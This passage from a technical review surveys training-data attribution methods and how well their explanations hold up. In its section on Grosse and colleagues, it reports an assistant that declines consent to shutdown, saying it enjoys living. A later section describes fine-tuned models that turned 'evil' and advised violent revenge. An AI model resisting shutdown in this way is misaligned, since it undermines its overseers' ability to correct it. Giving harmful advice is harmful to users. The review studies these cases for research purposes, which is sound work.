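*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) proposes a selection relevance score for judging a set of examples without retraining. The score measures how well the gradients of the selected examples can together reconstruct the gradient $g$ of the explained instance.

1. Put the gradients of the $k$ selected instances side by side in a matrix $A$.
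2. Find the weights $t$ that bring the combination $At$ as close as possible to $g$.
3. Replace them with the nearest weights that are non-negative and sum to one, so that irrelevant examples can't cancel out and each weight is a share of the explanation.
4. Compare the squared length of $g$ with the squared error of the reconstruction:

$$\xi = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert g \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert g - At \rVert^2}$$

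The score is $10\log_{10}\xi$, in decibels. At 0 dB, the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros, and at 10 dB its squared error is a tenth of the zero vector's. A second copy of an example adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the score penalises repetition.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models, OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion), on Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers. They drew 86,600 training instances as candidates and 1,000 other instances to explain. They ranked the candidates with DataInf, which approximates influence functions, LESS, which compares gradients, and BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words. From these rankings they selected sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples.

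They also tried a new strategy that selects for coverage, meaning that every candidate should have something similar to it in the selection. It starts from the 100 highest-ranked instances. The coverage of a set $S$ is $F(S) = \sum_i \max_{j \in S} \mathrm{sim}(i,j)$, and at each step the algorithm adds the instance $j$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\left(F(S \cup \{j\}) - F(S) + 1\right)^{\lambda}}{c_j^{\,1-\lambda}}$$

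where the cost $c_j$ is lower for more influential instances. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary ranking, and with $\lambda = 1$ only coverage counts. The table gives the scores in decibels for sets of ten.

| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential, either sign | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| Strongest proponents | −21.52 | −21.81 | |
| AIDE, without labels | −20.70 | −20.39 | 22.08 |
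| Coverage, λ = 0.5 | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
| DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Least influential | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

For both gradient-based methods, every strategy that started from the top of the ranking did far worse than random choice. Adding coverage and diversity helped by a few decibels, far too little to match random choice. Choosing the least influential instances worked best with these methods, but a simple search for shared words beat them all.

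This result is partly due to how the score works. The weights must sum to one, so they can't all be zero, and a set of long gradients can therefore score much worse than no explanation at all. At −22.87 dB, the squared error is nearly 200 times the squared length of $g$. A weighted average is never longer than its longest member, so at least one of the selected gradients must have been many times longer than $g$. The least influential instances scored −0.14 dB, which means an error about 3% larger than that of a vector of zeros, so they didn't help reconstruct $g$ either. Schoenegger and Roth argue that these instances support the prediction because removing them would hardly change it, but almost any irrelevant document would meet that standard.

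To validate the score, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one further step on the selected examples, and separately on random ones, and compared how likely the original output became. Over all the selections, the score had almost no correlation with this measure of support (0.09). Among selections above 0 dB, the correlation was 0.58, but when these were separated by ranking method, it was positive only for selections by shared words (0.48 to 0.53). For the two gradient-based methods, it was between −0.06 and −0.42. The validation therefore supports using the score for examples chosen by word overlap, but not for examples chosen by influence. Schoenegger and Roth also stress that a relevant selection isn't necessarily faithful to what happened in training.

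### What people do with influential examples

Most experiments with people have not used influence to choose the examples they show. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey written in 2022, Ma (2024) notes that the examples in such studies usually come from a search for similar instances with the same label. The results may not apply to influential instances, which can look nothing like the input.

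Bhatt and colleagues showed 20 people with computer science experience ten clothing images chosen by influence alone and ten chosen by DIVINE, and asked them to rate the resulting model's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The average was 2.6 for influence alone and 4.1 for DIVINE. Both sets explained the same model, so the difference in trust came from the examples shown, not the model's quality. When asked which method best explained one misclassification, half the participants chose DIVINE, 30% chose relative influence and 20% chose influence alone. One participant complained that the DIVINE examples might include "conflicting and uncomparable" items.

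A second experiment measured understanding more directly. Another 20 people saw 5 or 10 points on a grid, coloured by the model's predictions, and drew the line they thought separated the two classes. Bhatt and colleagues scored how closely the direction of each line matched the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. With ten points, the average score was 0.99 for DIVINE, 0.39 for influence alone and 0.33 for random points. This is a large effect, but spread-out points make any straight boundary easier to draw. Without a comparison with points chosen for diversity alone, we can't tell whether influence contributed anything.

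Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, studied trust in predictions of water-pipe failures. The predictions came from two networks, one 90% accurate and the other 55%. Participants saw the pipe in question plotted against the ten training pipes ranked highest for influence, the ten ranked lowest, or both. The examples raised trust significantly only when they came from the top of the ranking and the network was the accurate one, which is appropriate because the weaker network deserved less trust. However, Zhou and colleagues treat the bottom ten as the pipes least similar to the one in question. If the ranking kept the sign of the influence, those pipes would be ones with a strong influence in the opposite direction.

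Preferences are weaker evidence still. In a bachelor's thesis, *A Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods*, de Kruif (2023) asked people to compare lists of five training claims for a fact-checking model. They preferred lists chosen by influence functions or TracIn 32.5% more often than lists chosen by embedding similarity. Nematov and colleagues surveyed 33 volunteers using examples that AIDE had chosen, largely by similarity, from among the influential ones. All said the contrast between groups of examples helped them understand the predictions. Between 60% and 81% found each of the three less familiar groups useful, depending on the group, the kind of prediction and the volunteers' expertise. The survey included no comparison method, and the volunteers didn't have to make decisions using the explanations.

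### Reliance on right and wrong advice

The best evidence about how examples affect people's decisions comes from research on examples chosen by similarity. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify the species of birds in 12 photographs, with a reference image for each species. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right for 7 of the 12 photographs.

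Each participant saw the suggestion in one of four ways: alone, with a heat map of the pixels that mattered, with two training photographs, or with heat maps drawn on those two photographs. The photographs were unlabeled and had the embeddings closest to that of the bird in question. The table's fourth column counts only cases where the participant was initially wrong and the AI was right, and the last column counts the reverse.

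| Shown with the suggestion | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heat map | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Photographs with heat maps | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw photographs followed the AI's advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw photographs and compared them with the other groups. People who saw photographs switched to right advice more often than the heat-map group, by 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points (99% confidence interval). They resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation, by 1.0 to 24.6 points (95% confidence interval). These effects roughly cancelled, so no kind of explanation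 made the final answers more accurate than the AI's suggestion alone did. The sizes of the effects are uncertain because the intervals are wide and the analysis was exploratory.

A second task suggests why the photographs misled people. Participants guessed the AI's suggestion for four new birds from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both photographs showed the species it had named, people guessed its answer 33.6 points more often than with a heat map. The photographs helped people predict the AI's answer without showing whether it was right. Two photographs of the wrong species can easily seem to confirm that answer if they resemble the bird in question.

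Other studies conflict on whether examples help people judge advice. Casolin and colleagues report that Humer and colleagues found examples helpful for spotting wrong advice about images, while Wang and Yin found that explanations based on the input's features helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but that examples did not. In a clinical task, Du and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people accepted recommendations.

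Opponents might help people resist wrong advice because they are evidence for a different answer. However, AIDE shows them only for predictions that are ambiguous or already known to be wrong, and someone deciding whether to trust a prediction doesn't yet know which kind it is.

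## What influential examples reveal about image and text models

Researchers also use influential examples to study what a model has learned. They look at the highest-ranked training examples for a few predictions, notice what those examples share, and infer what the model relies on. In most published cases they stop there, but in a few they also changed the data or the training procedure and retrained the model to check the inference.

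### A dog that helped to classify a fish

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang compared two models that tell dogs from fish. One was Inception v3, an image network in which they trained only the last layer. The other was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which measures the similarity of two photographs by the distance between their pixels. They trained both models on 900 photographs of each animal. They then chose a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly and used influence functions to score the training images.

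For the support vector machine, influence depended mostly on pixel distance. Nearby fish images mostly helped, nearby dog images mostly hurt, and distant images had almost no influence. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. Koh and Liang inferred from Inception's two most helpful images that it had picked up the distinctive features of a clownfish, while the support vector machine had matched images superficially. Both fish and dog images could help Inception, and its fifth most helpful image was of a dog.

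The influence formula shows how that can happen. Training only the last layer amounts to fitting a logistic regression to the embeddings $h$. Let $y$ be +1 for a fish and −1 for a dog, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Then

$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}(z_i, z) = \frac{1}{n}\, y\, y_i\, (1-p)(1-p_i)\; h^\top H^{-1} h_i$$

For a training image of a dog, $y\,y_i$ is −1. The image helps if $h^\top H^{-1} h_i$ is also negative, which roughly means that its embedding points away from the fish's. With an RBF kernel, the similarity between two images is never negative, so such cases are less likely.

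Koh and Liang did not delete the dog image and retrain, but their scores are probably accurate, because their estimates for another logistic regression closely matched the results of retraining. The claim about clownfish is weaker, since it comes from looking at two training images for one test photograph. The scores also leave out the data that trained Inception's other layers, and the network presumably learned to represent a clownfish from that data.

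A second experiment on the same network did involve retraining. Koh and Liang used influence functions to find the change to a training image's pixels that would most raise the loss on a chosen test image. They made a tiny change in that direction, retrained the last layer, and repeated this 100 times. The changes were too small to show up in an 8-bit image file. Altering one training image for each test image flipped 335 of 591 correct predictions, and altering ten flipped all but one. This is good evidence that influence functions can find training images that strongly affect a prediction. However, the images were edited to cause errors, so the experiment doesn't show what the network learned from the originals.

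### Proponents and opponents on ImageNet

The ImageNet network that misclassified a microphone as a band-aid was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and it labeled 73% of test images correctly. Pruthi and colleagues applied TracIn to its last layer at three checkpoints and displayed three proponents and three opponents for each of five test photographs. Of the five, the network misclassified only the microphone.

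For the other images, the opponents suggested which classes the network tends to confuse. A photograph of a church had castles as opponents, a Boston bull terrier had French bulldogs, and a wheel had loupes and spotlights, which are also round. A chameleon's opponents included an agama, a related lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit.

Pruthi and colleagues state that these examples, which rest entirely on inspection, are not an evaluation. The researchers also removed training images that the network misclassified from the raw rankings. Such images tend to get extreme scores for many unrelated photographs, so removing them makes the pattern easier to see but hides some of the highest-scoring images.

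A score for the whole image also can't show why the network linked the broccoli to the chameleon. The network may associate chameleons with green, bumpy surfaces, or the two photographs may have similar backgrounds.

### Which part of the training image mattered

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address this by scoring the pixels of a training image. In a linear model the split is exact. Suppose that every training point but one has zero for its second feature, and that the explained instance has only the second feature. The whole prediction then comes from one feature of one training point. Deep networks allow no such exact split, so Bacha and George use gradients twice:

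1. Compute the gradient cosine between the explained image and a training image.
2. Differentiate that cosine with respect to each pixel $x_i$ of the training image:

$$\text{map}(z_i, z) = \nabla_{x_i} \cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta), \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)\right)$$

3. Repeat this for many noisy copies of the training image and average the maps, because a single map is hard to read.

The map depends on the image being explained. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the person's region mattered most when the explained image showed a person, and the dog's region mattered most when that image showed a dog.

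Bacha and George used the maps to explain why a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had labelled a sheep "dog". The two training images that counted most against the right answer were a dalmatian, which looked rather like the sheep, and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together. In the second image, the map highlighted the dog. These images plausibly contributed to the error, but the researchers didn't test this by removing either one and retraining the model.

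They describe their quantitative test as masking training images and retraining, but it takes only one further training step. They trained a small network on 90% of CIFAR-10's training images and held out the rest. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 most helpful held-out images. They then masked all but a given share of each held-out image's pixels, took one gradient step on the masked images, and measured the change in loss on the test image.

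| Share of pixels kept | Random pixels | Highest-ranked pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 40% | +0.050 | −0.052 | −0.103 (−0.147 to −0.059) |
| 60% | −0.031 | −0.086 | −0.055 (−0.096 to −0.013) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

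The highest-ranked pixels lowered the loss more than random ones did, at least when the mask covered 40% or more of the image. So the maps identify pixels that the network would respond to if it trained on the image now. The network had never trained on these images, though, so the test doesn't show which pixels it had learned from.

An experiment with a planted shortcut gives better evidence on that question. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights the important parts of the input, highlighted the sheep in the misclassified photograph. It could not have highlighted the square, because the photograph didn't contain one. The training-image maps did highlight the square. When the researchers varied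 the share of training images with the square, the maps gave it more weight as the network depended on it more. This is the strongest of their results, because they trained a new network for each share and knew the cause in advance. However, it concerns a bright artificial mark that anyone looking at the training images would notice.

### A politician and three artists

The DBPedia dataset consists of short encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. Pruthi and colleagues trained a simple model based on word embeddings on 560,000 of them and reached 95.5% accuracy. One test entry, for the Spanish prime minister and president Manuel Azaña, belongs to the class "OfficeHolder", and the model classified it correctly. Its three strongest opponents all belong to the class "Artist":

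- Mikołaj Rej, a Renaissance poet whom the entry also calls a politician and musician
- Justin Jeffre, "an American pop singer and politician"
- David Kitt, a musician whose father is a politician

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that entries like these introduce a correlation between politicians and artists. All three contain the word "politician", and a model that mostly pools word vectors would have trouble distinguishing a politician from a politician's son. But Azaña's entry doesn't contain the word, so the explanation works only if the model represents "politician" much as it represents "Prime Minister" and "President". Another possibility is that the model represents all short biographies similarly because they include dates and places of birth. Replacing "politician" in the artists' entries and retraining would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers relied on inspection,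 again after removing misclassified training entries.

### Shortcuts in text classifiers

A text classifier that has learned a shortcut can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov looked for such shortcuts in 2020 by applying influence functions to sentiment classification and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) cite that work as showing that instance attribution can reveal when an inference model relies too much on word-level signals, such as the number of words the two sentences share. Pezeshkpour and colleagues later found the same pattern on the HANS dataset with some attribution methods but not others.

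*Concept Influence* cites the same 2020 work for the finding that influential examples often share many words with the explained instance. If a method tends to retrieve texts with matching words whatever the model has learned, the overlap is poor evidence of a shortcut. One way to test whether the model relies on the suspected shortcut is to intervene on it during training and check whether the errors become rarer.

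Influence tuning does this for shortcuts that are already known. Han and Tsvetkov trained BERT to separate short sentences from long ones. They put the word "Negative." before 90% of the short sentences and "Positive." before 90% of the long ones, so the model could do fairly well by reading only the first word. For a given sentence, they then compared two groups of training sentences from the same class, group $A$ with the same first word and group $B$ with the other. The first word should not matter to a model that judges length, but for a typical sentence, the average gradient cosine was 0.15 higher with group $A$ than with group $B$.

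The method turns this gap into a second loss:

$$J = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in A} \mathcal{I}(z_i, z) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in B} \mathcal{I}(z_i, z)\right)^2$$

Training alternates between the ordinary loss and $J$. The influence scores are computed from gradients, so lowering $J$ requires second derivatives. A simpler version, which Han and Tsvetkov call embedding tuning, uses only the last-layer weights for the correct class. As in logistic regression, the cosine between the gradients of two instances with the same label then equals the cosine between their embeddings, and ordinary training code can handle this version.

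They tested both versions on sentence length and on a grammatical task. In the grammatical task, the model should check whether the main verb ends in "-ing", but in 99.7% of the training sentences it could instead check whether "the" or "a" comes first. Both shortcuts are much less reliable in the test data. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five random seeds.

| Training method | Sentence length | Verb form |
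|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no shortcut in the data | 85.0% | |

Adversarial training, the baseline, penalises the network if a second classifier can recover the shortcut from its embeddings. Influence tuning and embedding tuning both beat ordinary fine-tuning by a statistically significant margin. Han and Tsvetkov say both methods also significantly outperform adversarial training, but the significance tests they report compare each method only with ordinary fine-tuning.

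This result comes from newly trained models, so it is much stronger evidence than inspecting examples. Training that narrowed the gap in influence between the two groups also made the model depend less on the first word, which supports the claim that the gap is a sign of the shortcut. The result is weaker evidence for the value of influence itself, because embedding tuning did about as well, and it only makes the model represent sentences of one class alike whatever their first word. The method also requires someone to name the shortcut and label the training instances that contain it, although labels for 5% of the sentences still gave 78% accuracy on the length task.

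Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) report a less encouraging result in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small language models on inference, fact-checking and multiple-choice questions, and collected the ten most influential training instances for every test instance. For one model on the inference task, all of these lists together contained only 30 of the 10,000 training instances. Fine-tuning models on influential instances alone worked no better than fine-tuning them on random ones. This doesn't refute the scores, because an instance can matter to a prediction without being good training material on its own. But lists that keep repeating the same 30 instances tell us little about individual predictions.

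### When the output is a passage

A classifier's output is one of a fixed set of labels. A language model's output is a passage, as an image generator's is a picture, and neither comes with a list of alternatives. Grosse and colleagues therefore attribute the log-probability of the completion $y$ given the prompt $x$, which is a sum over the tokens of the completion:

$$\log p(y \mid x;\theta) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1};\theta)$$

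An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the training text would multiply the probability of the whole completion by $e$, or about 2.7. For a completion of 100 tokens, that raises the probability of each token by only about 1% on average. Longer completions have more tokens to influence, so scores for completions of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

The explanation also depends on the answer's exact wording. A model can refuse a request in many ways, and the score applies only to the refusal it produced. A training text can score highly because it contains one unusual phrase from the answer, even if it has nothing to do with the refusal. Opponents are also harder to interpret than in a two-class classifier, where evidence against one label is evidence for the other. A text that makes a generated passage less likely might favour a different answer or the same answer in other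 words.

Text has the advantage that the score of a training example can be divided among its tokens. A reader can then see whether the influence comes from the whole text or from a single phrase.

### What Grosse and colleagues found in 2023

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained language models from Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. All are small by current standards. For most explanations, the researchers used EK-FAC to score at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each.

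In a well-known example, a user asks an AI assistant whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant declines and says that it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model studied, the 20 training sequences that most influenced this answer shared short strings of words with it, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

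Other answers followed the same pattern. For a word problem about selling clips, the smallest model's influential sequences included a legal text about the clips on an elevator cable, while the largest model's included worked mathematics. For a search algorithm with disguised variable names, the largest model's influential sequences included the same algorithm written in another programming language. Simple facts were an exception, because even the smallest model's influential sequences often contained the fact.

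The researchers selected these examples. They left out sequences whose influence was concentrated on a handful of tokens, because such sequences often looked irrelevant, and sometimes showed a lower-ranked sequence instead of the first. In a more systematic test, they took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two answers, translated the questions and answers into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same English sequences again. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated answers for the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

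Influence was also spread over many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. A single sequence rarely had an influence above 0.1. The researchers found no clear case of an assistant's answer copied from one training text, except when they asked for famous passages. For those, the highest-ranked sequences always contained the passage, so the method can detect obvious copying.

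The most surprising finding was that influence depended on word order. The researchers invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much different made-up sentences would influence the model's prediction of the name. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. If the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the fact didn't change what remained, so apparently only the name itself still had an effect. Order had a similar effect in translation. For a text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations, the influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation was 0.116. With the order reversed, it was 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

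The proposed explanation is that a network represents the words it has read mainly in its lower layers and the words it is about to predict in its upper layers. If so, learning from a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would change the wrong layers. This is a hypothesis, and no model was trained on the made-up sentences.

Grosse and colleagues didn't test these findings by retraining, which would have taken far too much computing power. They checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function instead, and they note that a model might still learn to generalise across word orders in ways that influence functions miss. They also computed the scores on pretrained models, although the answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The Hal scene may therefore help explain why a pretrained model can produce a plea for survival, but not why the assistant chose that answer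 over another. Given these limits, I put more weight on the comparison between model sizes and on the word-order experiments than on any single striking text.

### Attributing a concept instead of one output

*Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not check whether high-scoring texts have the property of interest. A text may score highly because of another feature that often occurs alongside that property. Retraining can settle such questions, but it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining.

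Another response is to define the behaviour more carefully before computing any scores. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, write many prompts and give each one two completions, $y_+$ with the concept and $y_-$ without it. For the concept of a giraffe, a prompt about something "elegant" and "tall" seen through a window might continue with "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". They then attribute the difference

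$$\phi = \frac{1}{T_+}\log p(y_+ \mid x;\theta) - \frac{1}{T_-}\log p(y_- \mid x;\theta)$$

where $T_+$ and $T_-$ are the numbers of tokens. Dividing by length stops long completions from dominating. The researchers scale the gradient of each difference to length 1 and average over the prompts, so that the quirks of any one wording tend to cancel. They use the scores to decide which examples should count most when they steer a model by altering its activations, and they test the steered outputs, so their results don't show what the model learned from its training data.

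*Concept Influence* does without target completions altogether. It starts from a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer that corresponds to a concept, such as an "evil" persona. If $a(x)$ is the vector of activations for an input $x$, then $v \cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Putting this quantity in place of the loss gives the influence of a training instance on the concept:

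$$\mathcal{I}_v(z_i) = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\left(v \cdot a(x)\right)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)$$

With this sign, the score is positive when training on $z_i$ strengthens the concept. Removing the Hessian and then simplifying the gradients gives two much faster scores. The projection difference measures how far the activations for the training answer differ along $v$ from those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector filter measures only the training answer's activations along $v$. For 1,000 training examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds and the vector filter took 57 seconds.

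In one example, a fine-tuned model advised a user to take violent revenge, in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. When the researchers grouped the influential training data by topic, ordinary influence functions pointed to legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept scores pointed to oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This comparison relies on inspection, and a method that looks for an "evil" direction could be expected to return evil-sounding topics.

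The retraining tests are more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, fine-tuned the model again, and used another language model to rate how evil the answers were. Removing these examples lowered the rating substantially. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a worse model than training on the full dataset. The concept scores separated the data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The vector filter did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the data consisted of mathematical mistakes.

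A final experiment used OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The vector filter gave the best compromise. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that the filter ranked safest also scored 67, with an evil rating of 0.8.

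These experiments show that the rankings identify groups of training data that change a model's behaviour. They don't show that the full influence calculation is needed to find those groups, since the best-performing score on OASST1 is computed without gradients or any estimate of the effect of training. The only intervention they test is leaving data out. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. It compares deleting influential fine-tuning examples with giving them more weight and with rewriting their answers, which keeps the prompts but changes the responses the model learns.

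## Applying the methods to other models and kinds of data

Researchers developed most attribution methods on networks that classify images or text. Whether a method can work with other models or kinds of data depends first on the inputs it requires.

### What each method requires

| Method | Repeated retraining | Parameters | Gradients | Hessian | Checkpoints | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
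| Leave-one-out, subsampling, Data Shapley, datamodels | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Influence functions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, or an approximation | No | No |
| TRAK | A few models | Yes | Yes | Approximation | No | No |
| Gradient cosine | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| TracIn | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| HyDRA, in-run Data Shapley | No | Yes | Yes | Optional | The whole run | No |
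| MAGIC | Replays the run for each explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | The whole run | No |
| Representer points | Last layer only | Last layer | Last layer | No | No | Yes |
| Embedding similarity | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the methods in the first row work with any trainable model. The gradient methods work with neural networks and logistic regression but not decision trees. Someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks what TracIn, HyDRA, in-run Data Shapley and MAGIC need from the training run. Embedding similarity has few requirements, but a decision tree has no obvious embedding to compare.

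An attribution method can run on a new model and still give wrong scores if its assumptions don't hold. Influence functions, for example, need gradients and assume a convex loss. The program stops with an error if the gradients are missing, but if the loss isn't convex, it still returns a score for every instance, with no warning that the scores may be wrong. Accuracy therefore needs to be tested in each new setting.

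Training instances are easy to delete from some kinds of model. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a vote among the closest training instances, so removing one instance affects only the votes it took part in. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method that computes exact leave-one-out scores for such a classifier in time proportional to $n \log n$. They also say that machine unlearning, which edits a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a given instance, can replace retraining when it comes with a guarantee. The computation unlearning requires depends on the kind of model.

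### Four choices in every new setting

A new setting also forces four choices that hardly come up in image classification, where almost everyone makes them the same way.

Users of these methods have to decide what counts as an instance. A company that wants to pay artists for their pictures, for example, needs a score for each artist rather than each picture. Adding up the scores of an artist's pictures tends to understate their effect as a group.

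Instance attribution can also explain outputs other than predictions. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2024) consider the advice that a system might give to people it has turned down, for instance for a loan. The advice names changes to their data that would reverse the decision. To find the training instances that make these changes larger on average, Artelt and Hammer take one training step per instance, measure the average size of the changes before and after the step, and credit the difference to that instance. They average the results over many passes and random starting points. This is the ideal version of TracIn with the size of the changes in place of the loss. Working out everyone's advice after every step would take too long, so they estimate the size of the changes from the gap between the model's two class scores.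 The accuracy of the attribution scores therefore depends on how well that gap tracks the size of the changes.

The third choice is the loss that measures the output. For a generated picture, which has no correct label, several losses are possible.

Finally, people need to be able to understand the examples. Rows of a table are hard to read, so it helps to plot them on a map if they have coordinates, or to calculate which features of an influential row mattered most.

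### Patients and houses

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang used influence scores to find out why a logistic regression model misclassified children. The model predicted whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Its training data covered about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features per patient. The original data included 24 children under 10, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 4 children, 3 of them readmitted. The model trained on this modified data misclassified many children in the test set.

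The influence scores revealed the problem, but the model's weights did not, because 14 features had a larger weight than the one that marks a child. For a misclassified child chosen at random, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The one who had not been readmitted was a strong proponent, and the other three were strong opponents. Koh and Liang then estimated the effect of editing each feature of these four children, and the "child" feature had by far the largest effect.

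This result is convincing because Koh and Liang had created the cause themselves, and because influence functions accurately estimate the effect of deleting training examples in logistic regression. The scores may even be too low, since four patients almost alone determine the weight of the "child" feature and so have high leverage. But the case was easy, because anyone who thought to look at age could have found the same four children with a table of readmission rates by age.

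Pruthi and colleagues applied TracIn to a network with three hidden layers that predicted California house prices. Estate agents value a house by its comparables, similar houses that sold recently, and the researchers suggested that proponents could serve as the model's comparables. For houses in Palo Alto, an expensive city in the San Francisco Bay Area, the proponents came from elsewhere in the Bay Area and from Sacramento, San Francisco and Los Angeles. One was on Santa Catalina, an island also known for expensive housing. Instances with high self-influence came from densely populated places, where the researchers thought it reasonable for a model to memorise prices.

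The formula gives a reason to doubt that proponents are comparables. Let $r$ be a house's actual price minus the network's prediction $f$. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is $-r\nabla f$, and each checkpoint contributes

$$\eta_c\; r\, r_i\; \nabla f(x;\theta_c) \cdot \nabla f(x_i;\theta_c)$$

The dot product measures how similarly the network treats the two houses. If the dot product is positive, the training house is a proponent when the network undervalues both houses or overvalues both, and an opponent when it undervalues one and overvalues the other. A training house that the network prices correctly gets a score of zero, even if it is identical to the explained house.

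Pruthi and colleagues offered the example as an illustration and did not check it by retraining. They also trained the network with Adam, although the formula is for plain gradient descent.

### Tree ensembles

Gradient-boosted trees are among the most widely used models for tabular data. They add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Fitting a tree means choosing its splits and then setting a value for each leaf. In *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) point out that leaf values change smoothly as an instance loses weight, while splits stay the same until they change abruptly. Ordinary influence functions therefore don't directly apply, because they need all of a model's parameters to change smoothly.

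LeafRefit and LeafInfluence handle tree ensembles by holding the splits fixed. LeafRefit removes an instance and recalculates the leaf values one tree at a time, because each tree depends on the predictions of the trees before it. LeafInfluence computes the derivative of the leaf values with respect to the instance's weight. This derivative is exact because the splits do stay fixed when the change in weight is small enough. Using it to predict the effect of deleting the instance entirely again assumes that the splits will not move.

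The three-point example shows when that assumption fails. A tree with one split, fitted to (1, 2), (2, 4) and (5, 1.2), has its best split halfway between $x = 2$ and $x = 5$. The left leaf predicts 3, the average of 2 and 4, and the right leaf predicts 1.2. The explained instance (3, 6) falls in the left leaf, so the tree predicts 3 for it. The table shows how that prediction changes after a deletion.

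| Deleted point | Tree fitted again | LeafRefit | Derivative from LeafInfluence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| (5, 1.2) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

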